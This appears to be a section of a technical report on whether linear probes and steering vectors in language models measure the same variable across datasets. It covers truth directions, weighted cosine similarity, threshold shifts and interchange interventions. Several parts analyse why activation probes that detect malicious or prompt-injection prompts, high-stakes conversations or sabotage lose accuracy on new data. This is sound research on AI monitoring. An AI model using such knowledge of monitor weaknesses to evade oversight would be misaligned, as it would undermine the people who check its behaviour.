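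The second case also illustrates Ying and colleagues' reply to studies of pairwise transfer, that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a shared direction. A probe that read only the shared coordinate would score 0.92 on every dataset. A probe trained on one dataset scores only 0.67 on the others, because it gives the shared coordinate a third of the weight it gives that dataset's own coordinate, which separates the training data better. When probes from several datasets are added together, their shared parts accumulate while the other parts point in different directions. The score on a new dataset therefore rises from 0.67 with one training dataset to 0.81 with six, and approaches 0.92 with many more.

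Azizian and colleagues ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, and the AUROC dropped substantially on all seven targets. Even the best combination of the six other probes, chosen using the target's own labels, did worse than a probe trained on the target. They treat this shortfall as direct evidence of orthogonal directions. But a weak shared direction would produce a shortfall too, since in the invented case no combination of the six probes can exceed 0.81. The better test for a shared direction is how far the score stays above 0.5. At their default thresholds, probes trained on the other six tasks accepted 52% of correct answers on average and 34% of wrong ones, which suggests that a little information carried over.

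Training on more varied data seems to help probes transfer. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes transferred well to new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehoods and detected sabotage in new settings. Their strongest probes are non-linear, however, so this success does not show that a single direction carries the variable.

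A leave-one-dataset-out test can also overstate how well a direction generalizes. If a researcher leaves out one collection of trivia questions but trains on another, the test covers little that is new. The same is true if every dataset shares a shortcut, such as more negations among the false statements. The held-out dataset should differ from the others in topic, format and method of making false examples.

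Ying and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a joint probe. They altered the activations so that no linear probe could separate true from false in one of the five kinds of truth, then retrained a probe on each of the others. Each new probe was still perfect on its own kind, but it stopped transferring to some of the remaining kinds while still transferring to others. Because each probe was trained on only one dataset, its transfer can't come from adding together directions learned from several. The result therefore suggests that some groups of datasets share directions that others don't, though a shared shortcut could still explain part of the result.

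Ying and colleagues also extracted several general directions from the pooled data, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The first classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next few also worked on every dataset. This rules out the simplest orthogonal account, in which each dataset has only one direction and the general direction is their sum. In that case, once the sum was removed, any remaining direction that ranked one dataset correctly would rank another backwards. But sums could still explain the result if each dataset had several directions of its own, and the study found several for each. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of dataset-specific ones.

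### Comparing the directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Azizian and colleagues found that most of their cosines were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so a cosine well below 0.5 can still reflect a real similarity.

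The ordinary cosine also counts every coordinate equally, including those that hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 in the target dataset. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites, but they give almost the same score to every input because the second coordinate barely changes. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions contained most of the variation, so the weights could differ in thousands of other dimensions with little effect on the scores.

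Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the target dataset:

cos_Σ(u, v) = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv)),

where u and v are the weights of the two probes. This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. In the example it is 0.98 instead of −0.98. Because Σ comes from the target, the similarity between two probes can change when the researcher switches to another dataset.

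Ying and colleagues used this measure to compare each transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset. It predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary cosine predicted how much performance changed with an R² of only 0.35. The low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study are therefore weaker evidence of separate truth directions than the failed transfers are.

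Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the prediction is so accurate. Let s be the transferred probe's ratio of gain to noise on the target data. If the scores are normally distributed, the transferred probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the classes are also equally large and the target's own probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). When s is 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

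The relationship held on 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. The relationship weakens when the classes are very unequal in size or hard to separate. Its R² also fell to 0.79 when the target's probe was the average of the true examples minus the average of the false ones.

The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for saving work, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and a researcher with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. It also isn't independent evidence that two probes detect truth, since their scores will correlate just as well if both detect the word "not".

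Even a low weighted cosine doesn't prove that truth affects the activations differently in the two datasets. A trained probe's weights depend on the noise as well as the loadings, because training gives more weight to coordinates with less noise relative to the signal. Suppose the loadings are (3, 3) in both datasets, but the noise on the two coordinates has standard deviations of 1 and 3 in A, and 3 and 1 in B. The best weights are then proportional to (9, 1) in A and (1, 9) in B. Their ordinary cosine is 0.22, and their weighted cosine on B is 0.57. A's probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on A and 0.78 on B, although a step from false to true moves the activations by the same amount in both. A researcher who wants to compare the loadings themselves should use the differences between class averages instead of the trained weights.

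## Equal units and equal zero points in probe scores

A probe that ranks examples correctly in every dataset may still fail the metric rung, which requires a common unit, or the scalar rung, which also requires a common zero point. Researchers have to check the unit first. If the units differ, the difference between two datasets' scores changes with the level of the variable, so there is no single offset to estimate.

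### Comparing gaps along one direction

To compare units, a researcher projects the activations from every dataset onto the same direction and compares the gains. A dataset's gain is the difference between the average scores of its positive and negative examples.

The choice of direction can bias the comparison. Suppose the loadings on two coordinates are (3, 1) in dataset A and (1, 3) in dataset B. Along A's own direction, (3, 1), the gain is 10 in A and 6 in B. Along B's direction, the figures are reversed. A researcher who used either direction would conclude that the dataset it came from has the larger unit. The direction (1, 1) gives a gain of 4 in both datasets, although their loadings still differ. Taking the direction from a third dataset avoids favouring A or B in this way.

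Some common ways of presenting results remove the unit. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. They projected each dataset's activations onto the line between its two class averages, then rescaled the line so that the positives averaged 1 and the negatives −1. Their plots show how much the classes overlap, but the rescaling makes the gap between class averages equal to 2 in every dataset. Their measure of separation, the discriminability index d′, is the ratio of gain to noise, so it has the same limitation as the AUROC.

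Even a raw gap can mislead if the step from negative to positive is larger in one dataset than in another, as in the earlier example of a network that was less confident about sums than about cities.

### Comparing responses to equal doses

Steering is another way to compare units. The researcher adds the same multiple of the same direction in each dataset and measures how much the output changes.

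Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat with a multiplier of 1 on all 36 datasets and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer that showed the target behaviour. The average effect varied widely between datasets. Steering lowered the log-odds on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with better separated classes had larger effects and fewer questions on which the log-odds fell.

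These results do not show unequal units for a shared variable. Each dataset had its own steering vector, the average activation for answers that showed the behaviour minus the average for answers that did not. A multiplier of 1 therefore moved the activations by the difference between that dataset's two averages, which could vary in length and direction across datasets. The datasets also covered different behaviours, so they had no single variable whose units could be compared. Where half the questions move the wrong way, the direction has no consistent effect to measure in any unit. Braun (2026) concludes in a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the network does not represent along a line.

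Steering more strongly does not always help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength, and some moved opposite to the intended direction.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer to an equal-dose test. It steers Gemma-3 12B to acknowledge a cue in its prompt, applying the vector from each dataset to all the others at a strength of 5. The effect depended mainly on the dataset being steered, and much less on the vector's source. Vectors from every dataset worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even those that had no effect on the data they came from. Because the same vector gives every dataset an identical push, the different effects show that the output responds differently to it. This difference may not come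 from unequal units, since one dataset may leave less room for improvement than another.

A single dose is hard to interpret because, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. In the invented example below, dataset B responds twice as strongly as A to each unit of dose, while C responds as strongly as A but starts from a higher baseline. The middle columns show how many percentage points steering adds to the probability of the target behaviour.

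| Dataset | Log-odds at dose α | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 | Dose 8 | Dose that reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | α − 4 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 48.2 | 96.4 | 4 |
| B | 2α − 4 | 10.1 | 48.2 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 2 |
| C | α − 2 | 15.0 | 38.1 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 2 |

The effect in B is 4.8 times the effect in A at dose 2, but the two effects are almost equal at dose 8, although the ratio of the units is always 2. C appears about five times as responsive as A at dose 1 but slightly less responsive than A at dose 8, although their units are equal.

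Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this kind of reversal in real models. Pinto steered the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that call tools, over a wide range of doses. In all five cases scored, steering was more effective in the agent than in chat at some doses and less effective at others. For one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. A researcher who tested only one dose could therefore have concluded that steering was more effective in the agent or that it was less effective, depending on the dose.

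Pinto recommends comparing the doses at which each response reaches its halfway point. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached this point at 62% of the dose it needed in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more as an agent than in chat, although this difference was uncertain when Pinto excluded the highest doses. The halfway dose is a better summary than the effect at one dose, but it still depends on both the unit and the baseline. B and C both reach 50% at dose 2, for different reasons. Pinto checked whether unequal baselines could explain the shifts and rejected that explanation for the models tested. Plotting log-odds against dose separates the unit from the baseline. The slope gives the unit (1 in A and C, 2 in B), and the height at dose zero gives the baseline.

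### What leaving a dataset out can show

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, a much larger collection than the truth studies used. Malicious prompts make up 47% of the collection. Some ask for harmful content, and others try to make a model ignore its instructions. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation, which puts examples from every dataset into both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. The drop was 8 points in Gemma-3-27B and between 15 and 17 points in two small Qwen models.

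Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before calculating the AUROC, so this drop mixes failures of ranking with shifts in the zero point. An offset cancels only when the positive and the negative come from the same dataset. The invented datasets A and B from earlier both had a gain of 2 and noise of 0.5, but their offsets were 0 and 3. The probe's AUROC is 0.998 within each dataset, but it falls to 0.77 if the researcher pools equal numbers of examples from both, because most of A's positives score below B's negatives. Fomin also trained a separate probe for each held-out dataset, which can add further shifts.

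The AUROC within each dataset would separate these causes, but it can be computed only for datasets that contain both classes. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In the other six, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking itself was poor in at least one of them.

In cross-validation, a probe can also score higher by detecting which dataset a prompt comes from. If every email in the collection is harmless, email formatting predicts the label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset from the raw activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each intended to represent one concept.

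Measurement invariance can hold even when the datasets are easy to tell apart. Emails and coding questions should have different average activations, but this doesn't affect a fixed probe's scores if the differences lie only in directions to which the probe gives no weight. Fomin found that 9.2% of the probe's weight lay in the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing those 16 directions raised held-out accuracy on one dataset by 21 percentage points, lowered it on another by 34, and lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. These directions therefore seem to carry some information about maliciousness as well.

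### Coefficient retention and loadings

Fomin also measured how much the probe's coefficients depend on individual datasets. For this he trained a probe on the sparse features, then retrained it 18 times, leaving out a different dataset each time. If feature j has the coefficient w_j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) without dataset i, its retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A value near 1 means no single dataset accounts for much of the coefficient. A value near 0 means the coefficient almost vanishes when one dataset is removed, and a negative value means it changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It falls to 14% at 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7.

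This resembles a test of equal loadings, since both check whether the relation between a feature and the variable changes with the dataset. But coefficients are a probe's weights, which can change while the loadings stay the same. For example, leaving out one dataset can move weight from one feature to another that carries nearly the same information. Fomin's features do seem to substitute for one another, since removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on held-out data.

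Retention can also be high when loadings differ greatly, because any two of the 18 retrained probes have 16 datasets in common. Suppose a feature has a loading of 3 in nine datasets and 0 in the other nine, all the datasets are equally large, and the coefficient is proportional to the average loading. Leaving out one of the first nine lowers the average from 1.5 to 24/17, or 1.41, so the retention is 0.94 and the feature counts as stable. An actual test of equal loadings would compare the datasets with each other and reject equality. Because retention uses the minimum, it can also stay near 1 when leaving out one dataset doubles the coefficient.

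If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, the variable never changes there, so the dataset has no loading to estimate. Such a single-class dataset can influence a coefficient only through comparison with other datasets, and that comparison includes any difference in their zero points. Most of the shortcuts in Fomin's analysis came from single-class datasets. Low retention is a good reason to distrust a feature, but it does not show whether the datasets differ in their units or their zero points.

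### Why thresholds move

A threshold that works in one dataset and fails in another looks like direct evidence of a shifted zero point. For each held-out dataset, Fomin found the threshold on the probe's output that gave the highest F1, a score that combines the share of malicious prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, on an output that runs from 0 to 1.

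The best threshold also depends on the fraction of examples that are positive. Suppose negatives score 0 on average and positives 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half the examples are positive, a threshold of 1 makes the fewest errors. If 95% are positive, the best threshold is about −0.5, and if 10% are, it is about 2.1, even though each class's scores are distributed identically in all three cases. The threshold with the best F1 also falls as positives become more common.

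Fomin's figures allow a partial check of this explanation:

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Best threshold | F1 lost by using 0.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95% | 0.01 | 17 points |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 0.73 | under 1 point |
| deepset | 37% | 0.01 | 8 points |

If only the class balance differed, deepset would have the highest threshold of the three, but it ties with BIPIA for the lowest. Class balance may explain BIPIA's low threshold, but something else must explain why deepset's is so far below jayavibhav's. The 0.73 threshold is imprecise, since 0.5 works almost as well on that dataset. The gap could come from a different unit, noisier scores or the separately trained probes.

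The datasets that contain only harmless prompts avoid the problem of class balance, because a false alarm rate does not depend on the number of malicious prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate was 0.4% on Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and 17.4% on emails from the company Enron. But here too, each rate comes from a different probe. Comparing the zero points properly would require leaving out both datasets at once and scoring them with a single probe.

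### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* kept each detector fixed, set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, and then applied that threshold to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. MTK, one of the detectors, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. Its false alarm rate rose to 23.6% with Llama-2 and ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. A linear probe, which is closer to the model in this report's equations, had rates between 12.4% and 19.8%.

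Chance cannot explain most of these increases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) separates three questions about an alarm threshold: whether enough calibration examples support it, whether it catches a useful share of the positives, and whether the calibration data match the data in use. To answer the first, it gives a formula for the true false alarm rate when the threshold is the r-th highest of m harmless scores. If the threshold is the tenth highest of 200 scores, the expected rate is 5%, with a one-in-twenty chance that it exceeds about 8%. *Beyond AUROC* also allows for chance in the test prompts and puts the limit at about 9%, which most of its results exceed. Calibrating MTK on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms than calibrating it on Dolly, so the small sample was not the main cause.

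Part of the increase may come from how the detectors were built. Both MTK and the linear probe had other Dolly prompts among their harmless reference examples, which could lower Dolly's scores and therefore the threshold. This cannot explain all of the increase, because a simple detector that uses no reference examples and measures only how improbable a text is had false alarm rates between 12.2% and 17.4%. Its scores do not measure harm, so the two kinds of text must also differ in other ways. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection from real users, than from Dolly to either.

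Real users' harmless prompts may also be closer to harmful ones than Dolly's polite instructions are. In that case the probe's higher scores would be correct. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference, but the remaining prompts may still include milder borderline requests. WildChat's harmless labels were also assigned automatically, so some prompts counted as false alarms may be harmful.

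A single error rate also doesn't show that the scores have shifted as a whole. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise from 5% to 23.6% could mean that the average is 0.93 standard deviations higher, or that the average is the same and the spread is 2.3 times as large. Reporting the average and spread of the harmless scores would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show whether a higher average is a true difference.

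### Matching on topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, controlled for topic, one way in which harmless prompts differ. He trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then kept each probe's direction and threshold fixed and tested it on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an incident.

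In five models, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the thresholds also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs, compared with at most 1.2% of those in XSTest, a broader collection chosen to be challenging. In every model, the middle 80% of the harmless scores from the pairs lay entirely above the middle 80% from XSTest.

A large shift in the zero point may explain part of this failure, but something else must have changed too. The AUROC on the broad data was at least 0.996, which for normal scores with equal spread corresponds to an error rate of 3% or less at the best threshold. If only the zero point had shifted, a new threshold would have restored that error rate. But when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some pairs and tested them on others, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%. The AUROC on the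 pairs was only 0.70 to 0.86, so the gain had also shrunk relative to the noise.

Whether the higher scores on harmless requests are a measurement error depends on the variable being measured. If the variable is the harmfulness of the requested act, both sets of harmless requests should be at zero, and the probe's zero point has shifted. If the variable is the riskiness of the subject, a request about malware should score higher than most requests. Matching on topic shows that the probe responds to more than the requested act, but it does not ensure that requests from the two collections have equal levels of a graded variable.

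### Calibration against ratings

Graded ratings make this possible in principle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The training data were synthetic, and GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10. The probes' average AUROC on six outside datasets was above 0.91. Every dataset had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so differences in class balance cannot explain the results.

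The probes ranked examples well, but their scores were not on a consistent scale across datasets. McKenzie and colleagues drew calibration curves, which group examples by the probe's predicted probability and show the average stakes rating in each group. The curves differed between datasets and mostly showed that the probes underestimated the stakes. Calibration was especially poor for a set of posts about mental health and a set of medical dialogues, though the latter had only 86 test examples. To pick out the most uncertain cases, the researchers used those with scores nearest the median rather than nearest 0.5.

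A calibration curve differs slightly from a test of invariance. The curve shows the expected rating at each score, whereas invariance concerns the expected score at each level of the variable. Sočan's result about people with the same total score applies here too. If scores are noisier in one dataset, the same score implies a rating closer to that dataset's average, even when the unit and zero point are equal. This may have happened with the mental health posts, where the probes also ranked examples less well.

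### Testing for a shifted intercept

A stronger test would compare probe scores at equal levels of the variable. Raters who see neither the probe's scores nor the dataset names would rate every example on the same scale. One fixed probe, trained on none of the datasets, would score the same examples, and the researcher would plot score against rating for each dataset. Comparing the slopes of the lines would test whether the datasets share a unit. If the slopes match, comparing the heights of the lines would test whether they also share a zero point.

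In the next invented example, harmless prompts in a curated dataset have an average rating of 2, and each prompt's expected score equals its rating. Harmless prompts from real users have an average score of 3. The table gives three explanations for the higher average.

| Explanation | Average rating of real users' prompts | Their score at rating 1 | At rating 2 | At rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
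| True difference | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shifted zero point | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Larger unit | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

Under all three explanations, the average score is the same and a fixed threshold could produce more false alarms. Only the ratings distinguish the explanations, because the probe's scores amount to a single indicator.

The datasets must overlap in their ratings, and the overlap should include the middle of the scale. McKenzie and colleagues had ratings of the right kind but discarded examples rated from 4 to 7 to keep the labels unambiguous. This is sensible for training a classifier, but it is a problem for comparing zero points because it removes the borderline examples, which are the most likely to occur in both curated and real-user data.

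The ratings also have to mean the same thing in every dataset. If raters are more lenient towards casual language, researchers will mistake a shift in the raters' standards for a fault in the probe. Asking raters to compare pairs of prompts from different datasets, including a few prompts that every rater sees, would help to reveal this. To keep these judgements blind, researchers could follow Schwarz's check of his labels. He gave another model each request without its dataset, original label or probe score, and 94.2% of its judgements agreed with his.

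Noise in the ratings can also create a false shift. If real users' prompts are truly more harmful on average, they will also tend to be more harmful than curated prompts with the same rating, just as people with equal total scores can differ in Sočan's result. An invariant probe would then give the real users' prompts slightly higher scores. With two independent ratings of each prompt, the researcher can estimate the ratings' reliability and correct for the false shift.

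Rewriting prompts would be a useful second test. Schwarz's pairs keep the topic and change the harm, but a test of the zero point needs pairs that keep the harm and change whatever distinguishes the datasets. A researcher could rewrite curated prompts in the style of real users, have blind raters confirm that their level of harm has not changed, and score both versions with the same probe. If the rewritten versions score higher by the same amount at every level, the style has shifted the zero point. If the difference grows with the level, the style has changed the unit.

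## Moving a value from one dataset to another

A probe can rank examples well in two datasets, with the same unit and zero point in both, even if the network never uses the variable the probe reads. To test whether the network uses the variable, a researcher takes its value from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as it should given the inserted value. If the two inputs come from different datasets, the result also shows whether values from one dataset work in the other.

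### The interchange intervention

To know how the output should change, the researcher first writes a high-level model, a short algorithm with named variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, then whether those two results agree. They hand-built a small network to carry out this algorithm, using four neurons for the left pair and four for the right.

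An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a donor and a recipient. Suppose the recipient is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only its left pair matches, so the answer is "false". The donor is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only its right pair matches, so its answer is also "false". The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the donor and record the four neurons for the right pair.
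2. Run the network on the recipient, but give those four neurons the donor's values.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the output.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Both pairs now count as matching in the algorithm, so its answer becomes "true", and the network also answers "true". Neither input produces "true" on its own, so the network can't be repeating the donor's answer.

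Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of donor and recipient for the right pair alone. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

In a trained language model, a variable rarely has neurons to itself. Researchers look instead for a subspace, a small set of directions that carries the variable, and swap only the part of the activation that lies in it. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap as

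h_new = πh_donor + (I − π)h_recipient,

where π keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and I − π keeps the rest. A common way to find the subspace is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

### Four combinations of donor and recipient

In the version for two datasets, a researcher might take the truth value from "The city of Paris is in France. Is this correct?" and insert it into a run on "37 + 15 = 53. Is this correct?" If truth is one variable, the answer to the second question should change from "no" to "yes". With datasets A and B, there are four combinations to test:

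| Donor | Recipient | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The network uses the transplanted part in A |
| B | B | The network uses the transplanted part in B |
| A | B | Values from A work in B |
| B | A | Values from B work in A |

A low score from A to B means little without the score from B to B. If values from B don't control the output in B either, the transplant may be in the wrong place, or the network may have other ways to reach the answer.

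Muratore and Mathis's data on multiple-choice questions illustrate this. Their variable is the position of the correct option. One question asks what colour coconuts are and labels the four options X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. If the donor's correct option is in fourth place, a successful transplant makes the model answer "A". They changed the labels of donor and recipient separately, so that letters and digits act as two datasets. When they copied the whole activation at one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the recipient gave the predicted answer this often:

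| Donor's labels | Recipient has letters | Recipient has digits |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 75.3% | 7.3% |
| Digits | 86.0% | 49.3% |
| No transplant | 33.3% | 32.0% |

The scores without a transplant aren't zero because the donor and recipient have the same correct position in a third of the test material, so no change is needed there.

Positions from digit prompts work well in letter prompts, so testing only letters to digits would wrongly suggest that the two kinds of prompt share nothing. The 7.3% is partly due to copying the whole activation, which carries the donor's letter along with the position. The model printed that letter on 44% of these pairs, although it wasn't among the recipient's labels.

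A narrower transplant avoids much of this. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces of 16 directions on prompts with capital letters, then applied them unchanged to the new labels. Transplants between prompts with lowercase letters succeeded every time. Values from digit prompts changed the answer in capital-letter prompts on 92% to 96% of pairs, but when the recipient had digits, the answer matched the transplanted value on only 45% to 49%. The model answers 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so Muratore and Mathis infer that it doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits.

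The transplanted value is the one the model computed, which may differ from the researcher's label. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions. In 111 pairs, the model answered the donor question incorrectly. A subspace trained on the model's own answers transferred the wrong answer in 86% of these pairs, and a subspace trained on the correct answers did so in 72%. This affects comparisons between datasets. If a model judges 95% of the statements in A correctly but only 70% in B, perfect transplants of "true" and "false" will match the researcher's labels 95% of the time from A and 70% of the time from B.

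### Offsets and units in transplants

The same ladder applies to the choice of what to transplant. Suppose that the variable lies along one direction and that, ignoring noise, an input from dataset g with value z has the reading τ_g + λ_g z. Suppose also that the later layers use each dataset's own scale to convert a reading to a value. A researcher can insert the value z* from A into a recipient from B in three ways. In the table, z̄ is a dataset's average value and z is the recipient's original value.

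| What the researcher inserts | Value that the recipient acts on | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's whole reading | (τ_A − τ_B)/λ_B + (λ_A/λ_B)z* | Equal units and equal offsets |
| The donor's deviation from A's mean, added to B's mean | z̄_B + (λ_A/λ_B)(z* − z̄_A) | Equal units and equal average values |
| The difference between z* and z in A, added to the recipient's reading | z + (λ_A/λ_B)(z* − z) | Equal units and knowledge of z |

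Replacing the whole reading therefore needs scalar invariance, while metric invariance is enough for the other two, given their extra conditions.

The earlier datasets, A and B, both have a gain of 2, with offsets of 0 and 3. False and true statements therefore have readings of 0 and 2 in A, and 3 and 5 in B. If the answer switches from false to true halfway between these readings, it switches at 1 in A and 4 in B. A whole reading moved from A to B is at most 2, so the answer is always false. A whole reading moved from B to A is at least 3, so the answer is always true. The scores within each dataset are 100%, but with equal numbers of true and false donors, both cross-dataset scores are 50%, even though the direction and unit are the same in A and B.

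Transplanting deviations from the mean solves the problem when half the statements in each dataset are true. The means are then 1 and 4, so a true statement from A deviates by +1 and arrives in B as 5, and a false one arrives as 3. These match B's own readings. But if 20% of A's statements and 80% of B's are true, the means are 0.4 and 4.6, so a false statement from A deviates by −0.4 and arrives as 4.2, which falls on the true side in B. Balancing the datasets prevents this, as does measuring deviations from the average of the false statements in each dataset.

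When a variable takes only two values, the transplants can all succeed even if the unit is wrong by a factor of two. For example, a balanced recipient dataset with offset 0 and gain 4 has a mean of 2. Adding deviations of −1 and 1 from dataset A gives 1 and 3, which the recipient treats as values of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 1. Both fall on the correct side of the switching point, so accuracy doesn't reveal the error. Using a variable with many values is a stricter test, as is recording the log-odds of the answer.

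Log-odds can also distinguish lower confidence from a smaller unit, which labels alone couldn't do. In the earlier example, the loadings for sums looked 44% as large as those for cities because the network was less confident about sums, but a smaller unit could have produced the same figure. Suppose the log-odds of answering "yes" rise by 10 for each unit of the reading in statements about cities. A true statement about a city, with a confidence of 0.95, deviates from the mean by 0.45, which gives log-odds of 4.5. If the network is merely less confident about sums, transplanting the same deviation into a sum will also give 4.5. If the network instead uses a smaller unit for sums, its later layers must respond more strongly to each unit, and the transplant will give about 10. This comparison works only if both datasets end with the same question, so that the outputs have a common scale.

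### Transplants that worked

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recipient's deviation with the donor's. In a typical prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and the model must name the month that makes the same interval starting on May 13. To do this, it has to infer a difference of two months and add it to May. A second set of prompts uses hours on a clock instead of months.

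Arora and colleagues used every combination of the three months and split each activation into a mean, a part for each month and parts for combinations of months. The part for the first two months is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the mean and their separate effects. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this part was organised by the difference between the two months, and removing it sharply reduced accuracy. The parts for the other two pairs were also organised by their differences, but removing them had little effect. A probe could therefore have found all three differences, even though accuracy depended strongly on only one of them.

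They then removed the part for the first two months and inserted the corresponding part from the clock prompts, which restored the lost accuracy. They kept the months' own mean. Both sets contain every combination equally often, so the variable has the same average in each. The extra condition for transplanting deviations therefore also holds.

This transplant is a weak test because it inserts the same difference that it removes, so the correct answer stays the same. Arora and colleagues also replaced the average vector for one difference between months with the clock prompts' vector for a different one, and the model's answer shifted by roughly the intended number of months. They counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its three most likely answers. The unaltered model met this standard 85% of the time, and guessing would meet it 25% of the time.

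Transplanting the relevant part worked less consistently in later layers, where that part depends on all three inputs and is organised by the answer. It succeeded for some combinations of model and topic but not others. A likely reason is that the answer is a month in one dataset and a number in the other, whereas the difference between the first two inputs means the same in both.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, moved the difference between two values from some datasets to another. Each of their prompts describes a function, names a programming language, and ends with the same passage. The researchers blocked the model's access to the description while it wrote the program, so it had to work from the activations stored at the closing passage. To change a Java prompt from summing a number's digits to multiplying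 them, for example, they would average the difference in activations between those two functions over the other programming languages and add it to the Java run. Each difference is taken within a single language, so whatever is specific to that language cancels.

Christensen and colleagues counted an edit as a success if the new program passed six tests. In the strongest coding models, edits from other languages generally achieved most of the effect of edits from the recipient's own language. Edits from other languages failed in Pythia, an older model with little training on code. The evidence covers only four functions, chosen because the models could still write them without access to the description. The donors' and recipients' descriptions had identical wording, which the researchers think contributed to the high success rate.

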